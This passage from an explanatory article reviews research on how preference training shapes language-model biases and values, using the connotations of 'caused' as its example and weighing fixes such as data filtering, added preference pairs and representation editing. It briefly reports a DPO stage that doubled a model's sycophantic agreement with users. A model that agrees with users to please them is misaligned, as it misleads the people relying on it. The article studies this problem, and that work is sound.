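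Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The team used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and this method may also have preserved the model's leanings.

The figure of 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. The comparisons were general-purpose, and few may have involved freedom or love, so a targeted set might need far fewer. The researchers also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which may have limited how much the model could change. Closing the gap only means that the two models rank the words similarly, not that either ranking matches what people prefer.

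The main limit of this evidence for semantic prosody is that Christian and colleagues did not analyse any pretraining text. "Freedom" may appear near more pleasant words in Llama's training data than in Gemma's, or Llama's data might contain more passages that openly praise freedom. The companies might also have filtered their data or trained their models differently.

The results are also limited to one-word answers. Earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but even those are much shorter than a typical assistant reply.

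### Why comparisons can leave a leaning in place

Training on human comparisons of answers can't correct a leaning that the preferred and rejected answers share. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration. Training on example answers changed these positions quickly. Training on real chat logs raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points.

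Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They found that the preferred and rejected answers often differed in style or tone but took similar positions.

To test this explanation, they had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. When the supporting answers were preferred, support for immigration rose by 53 points. PPO, an older method that uses a reward model, barely changed it, probably because PPO penalises moving away from the starting model.

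A standard preference dataset probably contains few pairs of answers that differ only in whether the verb "caused" affected a verdict. If such an effect exists, ordinary preference training would therefore do little to reduce it.

The training method also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, made eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranging from one that gave the typical Republican answer to political questions to one that gave the typical Democratic answer. Further training on example answers could make any of them even-handed if the examples were roughly balanced. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a balanced dataset changed the models little, and the most partisan ones became even-handed only with a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included a reinforcement-learning method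 could not make the most partisan models even-handed with any mixture of answers.

These leanings came from post-training, and leanings from pretraining may be harder or easier to remove. Even when a model's answers change, the original association may remain. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training largely preserved the internal mechanisms behind stereotypes. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work in which DPO bypassed an ability from pretraining without removing it.

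### When training against bias makes an indirect test worse

In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype. The implicit prompts asked it to match "black" or "white" to words such as "wallet" and "revolver", much like Bai and colleagues' pairing test.

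Post-training reduced the share of biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised it on the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50% on the implicit prompts.

The proposed explanation is that the post-trained model processes "black" and "white" as colours in the pairing task, so its training against racial bias has no effect. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5% of the answers were biased against Black people. The researchers also took the 8-billion-parameter version's internal states for "black" and "white" from the pairing task and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word meant race or colour. The post-trained model favoured colour, while the base model favoured the two meanings about equally.

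They then tried to make the small model more aware of race. Replacing its internal states for "black" and "white" with states from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training its early layers on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced the rate to 42.3%, while training its late layers reduced it only to 58.7%.

The same training affected other tests too:

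| Layers trained | Biased answers to explicit prompts | Biased answers on a standard question set about race | Responses that gave no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

A response with no answer can't count as biased, so some of the improvement from training the late layers or all layers may come from the model failing to answer.

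The interventions support the idea that reading the words as racial terms reduces bias, but the explanation has weaknesses. Before the extra training, the small model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its safeguards were weak even when the subject was plainly race. Many of the 431 examples may also have taught it about fairness, since the one the researchers quote discusses unequal treatment at work. A base model may also simply be worse at following instructions, which would push its score on the pairing task towards 50%.

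The colour reading also needs an explanation, because colour alone gives no obvious reason to pair "black" with "revolver". Sun, Mao and colleagues say that the models link the colour black with negative ideas and that the reason is unclear. Semantic prosody may explain the link, since English has many phrases such as "black mood" and "black day". But "black" can also mean "gloomy" or "wicked", so it is a much less clear example of semantic prosody than the word "cause".

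Their remedy probably wouldn't work for "cause" as it stands, because it connects an ambiguous word to something the model has already learned about race. If Apsel and Jones are right that nobody has trained models to avoid prosodic associations, the model would have no such training to connect "cause" to.

### When preference training changes something else

Later training can also introduce problems. Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values expressed by a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at each stage of training in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* Values related to safety became stronger when the model learned from example answers, then weaker during direct preference optimization (DPO).

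The researchers could partly predict the changes during DPO before running it. For each comparison, they subtracted the model's internal state for the rejected answer from its state for the preferred one, then measured how closely the difference matched a direction for each value. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

Most of the change, however, came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests. Sun, Conmy and Engels think their method was probably detecting this rather than many separate values. Tests of prosody could have a similar problem. If a model judges policies described as having "caused" things more favorably after post-training, it may simply be judging everything more favorably. Researchers would need to check whether its judgments of policies described as having "produced" things changed by the same amount.

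*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same DPO stage also more than doubled the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users, which stayed high through the final stage. Half of the comparisons used a simple rule that ranked a large model's answers above a much smaller model's, and GPT judged the other half. Training on the rule-based half alone led to more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged half.

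### What could developers do about prosody?

If prosody biases a model's judgments, developers could change the pretraining text, add preference data, alter the model's internal representations, or leave the association alone and correct the judgments. Each option has drawbacks, partly because knowing a language includes knowing the connotations of its words.

Changing the pretraining text addresses the associations at their source, and Tice and colleagues showed that the effects of such changes can survive post-training. But if 70 of every 100 uses of "caused" are followed by something negative, a developer would have to delete 40 of those 70 to balance the remaining text. Many of the deleted sentences would be true statements about diseases, accidents and faulty machines.

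Replacing "caused" with "produced" in some sentences would leave the facts unchanged, but the model would learn a slightly false version of English. It might write that a gift "caused joy", or miss the hint of criticism when a reviewer says that a new manager "caused changes". It might also miss the kind of irony that interested Louw.

Removing text from the training data can also have unexpected effects. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained without particular sources, every removal raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance on one test and about religion on the other. Some of these increases could be due to chance. Removing text would also require developers to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage.

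**Adding preference data.** Developers could write pairs of answers about the same report, one based on the facts and one swayed by the verb. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that this clear contrast could work where ordinary comparisons do not. Adding these pairs would cost much less than repeating pretraining.

Later training could overcorrect. Liu and colleagues found that post-training exaggerated imbalances in its data, so a model could learn to ignore "caused" even when the verb is a useful clue. Arora, Schluter and colleagues warn in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that teaching a model one value can also change how it behaves on others and can make it more sycophantic.

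Correcting a reward model carries a similar risk. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a penalty for long answers while training a small Llama model. The model's answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere.

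An average score can also hide a bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and occupation, two tendencies that could cancel out in the total. Developers who correct for prosody should therefore report results for individual words, because a model that judges "cause" too negatively and "commit" too positively could look unbiased on average. The paper also found that models that avoid stereotypes more strongly can become less sensitive to context.

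Developers could find a direction for unpleasantness inside the model and remove it from the representation of "cause". This doesn't require new pretraining, but they would need to know which words to change and where in the model to change them. In later layers, where Wolfe and Caliskan found word and sentence valence mixed together, removing unpleasantness could make a model miss that a drug caused harm. Such changes can also damage unrelated abilities, as the unanswered questions in *Aligned but Blind* show, though training only the early layers did much less damage.

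Developers could leave intact the model's knowledge of how people use "cause" and correct its verdicts where that knowledge distorts them. To check for distortion, they could swap the verb in real reports, as in the synonym experiment, and see whether the verdicts differ.

This doubles the computation for each report and requires a list of synonyms that fit the context. Averaging the two verdicts would also discard a useful clue when a report gives few facts. The correction makes most sense for reports that already give the relevant facts.

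This is the best place to start because developers don't have to assume that the problem exists. If swapping the verbs makes no meaningful difference, they can leave the model as it is. If it does, they can use the reports where the verdicts changed to write the preference data.
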